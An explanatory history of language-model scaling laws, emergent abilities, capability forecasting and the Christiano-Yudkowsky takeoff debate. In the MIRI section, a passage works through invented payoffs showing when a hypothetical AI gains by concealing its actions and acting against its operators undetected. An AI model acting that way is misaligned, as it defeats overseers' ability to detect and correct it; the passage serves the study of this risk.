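For example, under the first law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.30. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of e^(−2.30), or 10%. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which lowers it to 1.93 and raises the typical probability to about 14%. The loss therefore falls steadily, but halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computing power.

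Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This encouraged people who expected known methods to be enough, since developers could keep lowering the loss without inventing anything. The type of network still mattered somewhat. An older type, the LSTM, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later ones.

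Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the laws, and acknowledged that this made it difficult to know when to trust them. They calculated that the laws had to fail at some point, because the loss predicted from computing power would eventually fall below the minimum allowed by the law for data. They expected this to happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was still many orders of magnitude away.

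### GPT-3's place on the curve

OpenAI came much closer to the estimated breaking point within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Following the analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI made the models much larger than usual for that amount of text. The loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of computing power, with only small deviations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the estimated breaking point.

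GPT-3 also showed that a lower loss could make a model better at tasks described in its prompt. Developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues had thought this ability might improve with scale because the loss did. Average scores on 42 tests rose steadily with model size, and they rose faster when the prompt contained examples.

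Results on individual tests were less regular. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right without examples and 86% with them, compared with a previous record of 68%. Presenting the task as fill-in-the-blank examples improved GPT-3's accuracy by 10% but reduced the smallest model's by almost 20%. No one could have predicted that reversal from the loss curve. GPT-3 got 71% on one set of trivia questions, beating specially trained systems, but only 30% on another, where the best system got 45%.

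### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed computing budget *C* can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. According to Kaplan and colleagues, most of any increase in that budget should go into model size, with the best number of parameters growing as *C*^0.73 and the data only as *C*^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their other exponents, since increasing the data tenfold reduces the loss more than increasing the parameters tenfold. But Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learn more from each token, and so need less text to reach a given loss.

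Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this balance was wrong. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways. All three gave exponents close to 0.5 for both size and data. The difference grows quickly with the budget:

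| With 100 times the computing power | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | × 29 | × 3.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | × 10 | × 10 |

Part of the error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the last steps make fine adjustments. The earlier study used the same schedule for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through it. These losses were measured before the fine adjustments, so they were higher than they would have been with a schedule planned for a short run. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the fit. Most of the earlier models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the true relationship curves slightly at larger sizes.

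DeepMind tested the correction directly. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. With the same computing budget, it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and took less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later partly reconstructed the data and challenged the confidence intervals that DeepMind had reported.

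GPT-3's loss almost exactly matched the 2020 law's prediction, which looked like strong confirmation. But the law described what one training method could achieve, and a better method was available for the same amount of compute. Most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens, far too few for their size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. A better training method can immediately move developers onto a lower loss curve, and extrapolating the old curve does not predict that shift.

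### Forecasting GPT-4

The strongest test of such forecasts from this period is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It used the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was very accurate.

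OpenAI also tried to predict something more useful, the share of attempts in which a model writes a working program. For a set of problems from a test called HumanEval, it found that

average of −ln(pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*)

with *α* and *k* positive. To see what this means, suppose that a certain increase in computing power halves the left-hand side. A typical pass rate of 10% then rises to 32%, and the same increase again raises it to 56%. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI predicted the results for one group of problems very accurately and those for four others almost as well. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

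The researchers could estimate a trend only for problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, and they excluded the 15 hardest problems. The method therefore cannot forecast an ability that the small models lack, which is a serious limitation for safety because developers worried about surprises would most want that kind of forecast. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, performance had worsened as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company also withheld GPT-4's size and computing budget, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

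### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

These laws concern training on text. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which they use after that stage to improve a model's reasoning, and into letting models work longer on each answer.

Reinforcement learning has a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-shape:

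*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*_mid the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness. A curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the score at 100,000. That forecast extrapolated computing power by a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had extrapolated it by a factor of 10,000. The ceiling depended on the details of the method. More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led with little computing power fell behind with more.

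Even a near-perfect fit to early training results can fail to show how training will continue. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a steady logarithmic rise to the first 200 steps of training, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, the curve for a model trained on mathematics kept rising, while the curve for one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning.

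Predictability also depends on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, so the researchers treated each test level as a contest between two agents and calculated Elo ratings from the results. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and forecasts worked across increases in computing power of up to 100 times. In the game Craftax, ten times the computing power added about 224 points, enough to beat the weaker agent on 78% of levels. Even in Craftax, though, the best model size shrank over part of the range as computing power increased, despite the smooth overall trend. The researchers argue against expecting such laws in every environment.

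No single scaling law covers the computing power used to produce answers, partly because developers can use it in several ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extending one line of reasoning, choosing among many finished answers, and searching through partial ones. More computation can make results worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%. Twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including the right answer, but a vote among them will usually pick the wrong one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps most when the attempts differ and the system has a reliable way to judge them.

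*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the size of problem a model can handle grows as a power law with its number of parameters. The length of its correct answers grows roughly as a power law with the size of the problem.

### Loss, ability and calendar time

People often conflated three claims about scaling: that loss is predictable, that useful ability is predictable, and that progress over the years will be gradual. There is strong evidence that loss is predictable when developers keep to one well-tested training method.

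Predictable training loss makes capabilities only partly predictable. Averages over many tests tend to rise smoothly, and OpenAI predicted most of a selected set of coding results, but individual abilities are harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces some of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability a model assigns to wrong answers. A model that assigns 30% to the right answer and 25%, 25% and 20% to the other three gets the question right. If it assigns 40%, 20% and 10% to the others instead, it gets the question wrong, although its loss on the right answer is the same. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. In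 2022, other researchers documented sudden gains on particular tasks.

The third claim does not follow from the laws at all, because they contain no dates. They relate loss to computing power, and how fast computing power grows depends on budgets, chips and decisions. Suppose one company uses ten times as much computing power for its best model every year, while another waits three years and then increases it a thousandfold. With the exponent of 0.050, and the initial loss set to 1, their losses are:

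| Year | Tenfold increase every year | One thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both companies stay exactly on the curve, but only the first produces the intermediate systems that gradual arrival requires.

The scaling laws give some indirect support to the view that advanced AI will arrive gradually. Because the exponents are small, a company that wants a much lower loss than its rivals has to spend vastly more than they do, and few could afford to spend a thousand times as much. This limits sudden drops in loss from spending alone, but better methods could still cause them, and the laws don't establish how much a small drop in loss improves a model's capabilities.

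A good forecast could also partly make up for a lack of gradual progress. The second company could train small models first and use them to estimate what the large one would do. OpenAI similarly justified its work on prediction by saying that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. But the forecast would have to cover dangerous abilities, and the scaling laws do not predict whether a safety method that works on the small models will work on the large one.

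### What the labs concluded

The researchers who discovered the scaling laws, several of whom later founded Anthropic, mainly drew a conclusion about speed. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, says that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. It also says that the scaling laws had partly justified the decision to train GPT-3, and that many of the company's staff had since believed in very rapid progress. Anthropic thought the evidence was strong enough to "seriously prepare" for rapid progress leading to transformative AI. Rapid progress is compatible with gradual arrival, but the company was drawing attention to how little time there might be.

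The founders also treated loss and ability as nearly the same thing. In a statement to a US Senate forum, Kaplan wrote that the team's laws had shown how to make AIs "smarter in a predictable way" by making them larger and training them on more data. The 2020 paper had measured how well models predict text and left open whether a lower loss would make them better at useful tasks. Kaplan's claim largely held for GPT-3 and later models when performance was averaged across tasks, but not for each task individually.

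Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that half of OpenAI's staff bet in an annual vote that AGI would arrive within 15 years, though they mostly treated the vote as fun. The vote does not show why they bet this way. In an interview for a16z's *Improving AI*, Dario Amodei, who guided the scaling-law project, named GPT-2 when asked what had made him so confident that the scaling laws would hold. He was therefore already betting on larger versions of known methods before the 2020 paper appeared, and its measurements gave OpenAI a much better argument for paying for the next larger model.

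## Emergent abilities and the limits of prediction, 2022

In February 2022, researchers at Anthropic, including several who had discovered the scaling laws, published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022). The paper argued that those laws let developers predict a large model's loss much better than its specific abilities. How much this matters for safety depends partly on why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, which researchers still dispute.

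### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The best-known example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects with four options per question. Its smaller versions scored under 30%, little better than guessing, and the full model scored 60%. Google models that write computer programs made very small gains over a hundredfold increase in size. Doubling the size again, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, then raised the share of correct programs from 6% to 13%.

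Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance on one task, rather than its average performance, to predicting the weather for one day rather than the average for a season, which is easier. Any one task contributes little to the average loss. Suppose a model can learn 100 skills, and its score on each jumps from zero to perfect at a different model size. The average score then rises one point at a time and looks smooth. That average may be enough for an investor, but a safety team needs to know about particular skills.

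Developers can also miss an ability because nobody thought to test for it. To demonstrate this, the Anthropic team gave its models short descriptions of real defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The team opposed using language models this way. The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and was not built for this task, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

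The team made five recommendations:

- Give academic researchers more computing power, since companies train nearly all the largest models.
- Improve "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
- Try out new forms of company oversight and government regulation.
- Build better evaluation tools, including some that search for unknown abilities.
- Study how often abrupt jumps occur, on which tasks, and whether anything gives advance warning of them.

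In the experience of Ganguli and colleagues, jumps occurred on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. Their recommendations did not include a limit on how much larger each new model could be. They expected many more companies to build ever-larger models despite the potential for harm, partly because a predictable loss makes the investment less risky.

### Steinhardt's argument about changes in kind

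A month earlier, Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had argued that people should expect surprises from larger systems in general. His *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) took up the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that "more is different", meaning that a large enough change in quantity can bring a change in kind.

Steinhardt gave four examples from the history of AI. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large amounts of data. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. Faster computers let deep learning overtake simpler methods that work better at small scale. GPT-2 and GPT-3 unexpectedly learned new tasks from their prompts. The last example was "grokking", which researchers observed in networks trained on artificial logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network got all its training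 examples right and almost all new ones wrong. Its accuracy on new examples began to rise only after about 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect by a million.

Steinhardt dated these shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends were breaking increasingly often. If so, extrapolating from past trends gives a reason to distrust extrapolation, because one of those trends is toward more frequent breaks. Four examples are few, and he acknowledged that his selection probably favored recent events, but he offered to bet that more shifts would follow. He thought machine-learning researchers typically based their predictions about 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophical reasoning, and recommended a more even split.

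Steinhardt used "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from greater scale, whether gradual or sudden, and "phase transition" only for sudden ones. His argument therefore counts more against the assumption that safety lessons carry over to later systems than against the assumption that AI progress is gradual. Even if such a change took several years, a lab could find that its safety lessons came from a different kind of system.

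### Which abilities jumped

In June 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted Steinhardt's general idea into a definition for language models. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of examples, including these:

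| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Doing better at math problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
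| Doing better at eight-digit addition by training with a scratchpad | LaMDA | 40 million |

The last two rows concern techniques that help only models above a certain size. Asking a small model to write out its reasoning can make its answers worse.

The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. PaLM, a family of Google models, did better than chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks on which GPT-3, at 175 billion, and LaMDA, at 137 billion, performed close to chance. Better training data may explain the difference.

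GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the test of word meanings in context, even at full size, and OpenAI suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or training objective. Google later scored above chance with a larger model of the same general type. Known methods were enough, which supports the same-methods part of the premise, but GPT-3's failure had been easy to misread and did not predict how the larger model would perform.

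Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers at many institutions. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of its tasks by hand:

| Pattern as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| No model beat chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other, such as noisy or worsening results | 40 | 19% |

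Performance jumped on about a third of the tasks, which fits Anthropic's description of a "minority" that was "not especially rare". The type of task was a poor predictor of jumps. Analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of jumps, while arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, even though the first famous cases involved arithmetic. What counts as "near chance" is a matter of judgment, so someone else might have sorted the tasks somewhat differently.

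### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Three researchers at Stanford offered a simpler explanation the following year. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

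probability that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens = *L*(1 − *p*)

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of complete answers that are correct rises from about 11% to 60%. The earlier rise from 50% to 70% per token barely changes that share, although it cuts token errors by 40%. Small tests hide early progress further. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 91% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

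If each sum in GPT-3's addition test has four digits and errors are independent, the same formula converts scores of 1%, 8% and 80% to accuracies per digit of about 32%, 53% and 95%. This is still a large improvement, but the skill no longer seems to have appeared suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of complete answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately created jumps in image-recognition networks. For example, accuracy on single handwritten characters rose steadily with network size, but seemed to jump when a network got credit only for classifying several characters correctly in a row.

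On BIG-bench, researchers found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of jumps. The 92% is the share of jumps measured with those two strict rules, not the share that became smooth under another rule. Checking whether a jump became smooth required model outputs, which were not always available. For LaMDA, jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

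Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the claimed emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not deny that language models could have emergent abilities.

### The replies

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation before Schaeffer's team tested it. They found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks kept improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They also scored three of the tasks with several partial-credit measures, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that some partial-credit measures are also sharply nonlinear. One of them is BLEU, a measure of translation quality that Steinhardt had used to show GPT-3's sudden gains.

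In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defended the all-or-nothing score, arguing that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and gains little from 37. The same applies to many dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer, where a near miss is still a failure. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Schaeffer's formula requires knowing the accuracy per token and assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

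*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens was only weakly related to the share of fully correct answers. A forecast of one would therefore be little help in predicting the other.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of math word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam,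 the probability the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat and then rose, so the jump did not come from marking each answer as either right or wrong.

The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warned that this does not necessarily mean better performance. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns only to spread its confidence evenly, its score falls to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, since a smooth improvement in Brier score could partly reflect better calibration without greater accuracy.

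If an ability appears when a model's loss falls below a threshold, developers can partly predict it. Once one model has crossed the threshold, they can use scaling laws to estimate when another model trained on the same data will cross it. But they cannot find the threshold by extrapolating the flat scores of weaker models, and it may change with different training data.

There is also evidence of abrupt change inside the networks. An induction head is a small mechanism in a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, it makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Anthropic researchers reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form during a short period of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. No scheduled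 change in the training settings coincided with this period.

Later work has partly explained when induction heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce the sudden change. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length. An abrupt change can therefore be predictable once researchers understand its mechanism well enough.

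These changes happen while a single model trains, whereas Wei's definition compares models of different sizes. A developer who tests a model often during training can notice such a change. The evidence shows that sudden internal reorganization occurs, but not that it caused the jumps on BIG-bench.

### How well abilities can be forecast now

By 2026, researchers could forecast many abilities reasonably well, but not reliably enough to assume that any particular ability would follow its trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse as the loss fell, changed direction or jumped. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in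 one study but improved steadily in another, which gave the models a different number of answer options.

More flexible methods do better. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the records of many publicly available models to predict how accuracy would develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. Even with an average error this small, the error on one dangerous task could still be large.

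Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law for loss if researchers tune them thoroughly. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256. Their method assumes that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. This lets researchers compare two designs with little compute, but as they acknowledge, the abilities can still be hard to predict.

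Training after the main stage adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that recent studies find it often brings out hidden abilities, so models built with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave an idea of how much work to bring out abilities matters, predicting in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that by the start of 2026 simple agents would solve 54% of the problems on a software-engineering test and the best agents 87%. They forecast from release dates, which assumes that the trend will continue, and warned that their predictions might be too low because they had not accounted for models that use more computation on each answer.

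Anthropic has also tried to forecast rare behavior in models that already exist. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but the model will do it about 1,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce the behavior and extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Such forecasts help a company decide whether to release a model, but do not predict what its next model will be able to do.

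### What the labs admitted

A lab that plans to make its next system safe by studying the last one has to foresee the next system's dangerous abilities, or at least find them before they do harm. The labs acknowledged this problem early in their own papers. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that harmful abilities absent from smaller models might emerge at scale and be difficult to anticipate. They warned that attempts to study harms with smaller models "may not accurately reflect what occurs in larger ones", though their own company relied on such findings carrying over. Wei and colleagues included a section on "emergent risks", such as inadvertent deception, that might exist only in future models. OpenAI admitted in its GPT-4 report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

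None of these papers treated unpredictability as a reason to stop building larger models. Anthropic's recommendations on red teaming and evaluation instead suggest testing a model between training and release. This requires less foresight, but testers still have to think of the right questions and draw out the model's best performance. People may also find a better technique after testing ends, as they did when they discovered that large models solve more problems if asked to write out the steps.

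The size of each step between models also affects how much warning developers get. A developer who went straight from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to the full model would have seen accuracy at addition rise from under 1% to 80%. Someone who also tested the 13-billion-parameter model would have seen 8% first, and could have taken it as a warning. Gradual progress therefore gives some protection even when nobody can predict the next ability, if developers test the intermediate models for it and act on weak results. It gives less protection against the failure that MIRI researchers feared, in which alignment breaks down when a system's capabilities suddenly generalize.

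## Objections from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the replies, 2021 to 2022

By 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. That September he and Yudkowsky began arguing about takeoff in a chat room, mostly over whether advanced AI would arrive gradually. Other researchers later joined them, and MIRI published the transcripts. In mid-2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, each published an essay arguing mostly that safety methods would stop working as AI became more capable.

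### Smooth on some measure

Yudkowsky started with a line-by-line commentary on "Takeoff speeds", Christiano's 2018 argument that powerful AI would arrive gradually. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before an extremely intelligent one, but not that the worse AI would have nearly as much effect. He thought people could always find a smoothly rising curve in hindsight, without having known beforehand which point on it would matter. The Wright brothers, for example, built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them was a slower airplane that already flew.

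In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the same rate of growth transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200.

The same dispute came up over GPT-3. One commenter pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have said in advance which score on that test would make a model useful. Christiano answered that he was just as willing to predict how many jobs AI would do or how much people would pay for it, and that Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he rejected all of these. Yudkowsky did not think anyone knew how to measure real progress in AI.

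Christiano's demand was fair, since anyone who predicts jumps should be able to say what will jump. But the 2022 work on emergent abilities supports Yudkowsky's point that individual skills can appear suddenly. Smooth revenue growth gives little warning of a dangerous ability that nobody sells or tests.

### Weak systems that change little

Yudkowsky also thought that AI could improve steadily without much effect on the economy. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. One reason was regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months, and governments might keep self-driving cars off the road until the world ended.

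His other reason was concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, while one that can hide everything is free to act. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI gains 100 points by acting against its operators undetected and loses 1,000 if they catch it. If it escapes notice with probability *q*, acting pays when

100*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 0.91

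At *q* = 0.90 it expects to lose 10 points, and at *q* = 0.92 it expects to gain 12, so a very small improvement in ability can completely change its behavior.

Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would stop AI from improving factories, solar panels, robots and chips. More importantly, he expected AI to speed up AI research long before it could do the research alone. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

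6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Practical limits would interrupt this series. Still, even in Christiano's gradual takeoff, there might be only about a year between AI that doubles the pace of research and AI that is far beyond human control, which is little time to learn from each system in turn.

In 2022 he replied to the point about concealment. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training would weed out a system that held back, and that people would see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one could design extremely advanced technology. This argument is a good reason to expect developers to notice abilities they train for, but it is weaker for abilities that no training task rewards, such as deceiving the developers.

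### Cheetahs, secrets and crowded fields

The two men had already disagreed about what the jump from chimpanzees to humans implied. Yudkowsky now imagined an investor who funds faster animals. For nearly all of human history, this investor would have had no reason to copy the human brain, because cheetahs were faster than humans. By the time humans could build cars, they could do almost anything else. General intelligence in AI might similarly look unprofitable, and so attract little investment, until very late.

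Christiano replied that AI should be compared to the engineer who designs a better robot, as well as to the robot. He argued that an AI that was mediocre at research would already be extremely valuable, and would probably arrive years before one that could take over the world. In his view, evolution had no equivalent stage, because natural selection could not use early humans to improve other species, for example by breeding faster cheetahs.

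Another disagreement was about where AGI would come from. Yudkowsky thought networks like GPT-3 had a broad but shallow kind of generality, and that a deeper kind existed which a small change in design might unlock. He thought the first dangerous system could be an odd prototype built outside the main line of investment, as the Wright Flyer was. This challenged the part of the continuity premise that said AGI would be built with the same methods as current systems, although Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from the main line of investment.

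Christiano agreed that his argument about heavy investment depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field. A commenter objected that such predictions depend on where one draws the boundaries of a field, since after any surprise a defender can say that the successful approach was a separate, uncrowded field. Christiano said he would be surprised if an obscure technology quickly overtook the best existing one at any task people cared a lot about, even one as broad as making money.

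In the same discussion, he put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his 2018 definition, at about 30%, and the probability of something as extreme as Yudkowsky expected at 10–20%. Even by this estimate, from the leading advocate of gradual arrival, a safety plan that works only if AI arrives gradually would have a risk of failure of about 30% or more.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, was more confident that AI progress would be continuous. He started from the 24% rate of big jumps in the sample of 50 past technologies and thought the probability for AI might be as low as 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his whole approach was wrong. Nuclear weapons had relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. The field was also 60 years old, so researchers had probably found many of the easy gains. Another reason for his low estimate was that the jump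 would have to come specifically near human level.

Events since 2021 mostly support Christiano's views on investment and methods. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the leading systems are large language models, the most heavily funded line of work. AGI is therefore less likely to come from an obscure prototype, but a sudden jump in capability could still occur within mainstream research.

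### Predictions they could check

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a clear counterexample to Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a new program, had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's earlier MuZero had used 200 million. But MuZero had also reached higher scores, and in a fairer comparison the gain was roughly fourfold. Christiano guessed that the gains of the previous two years had been about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not remarkable. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano.

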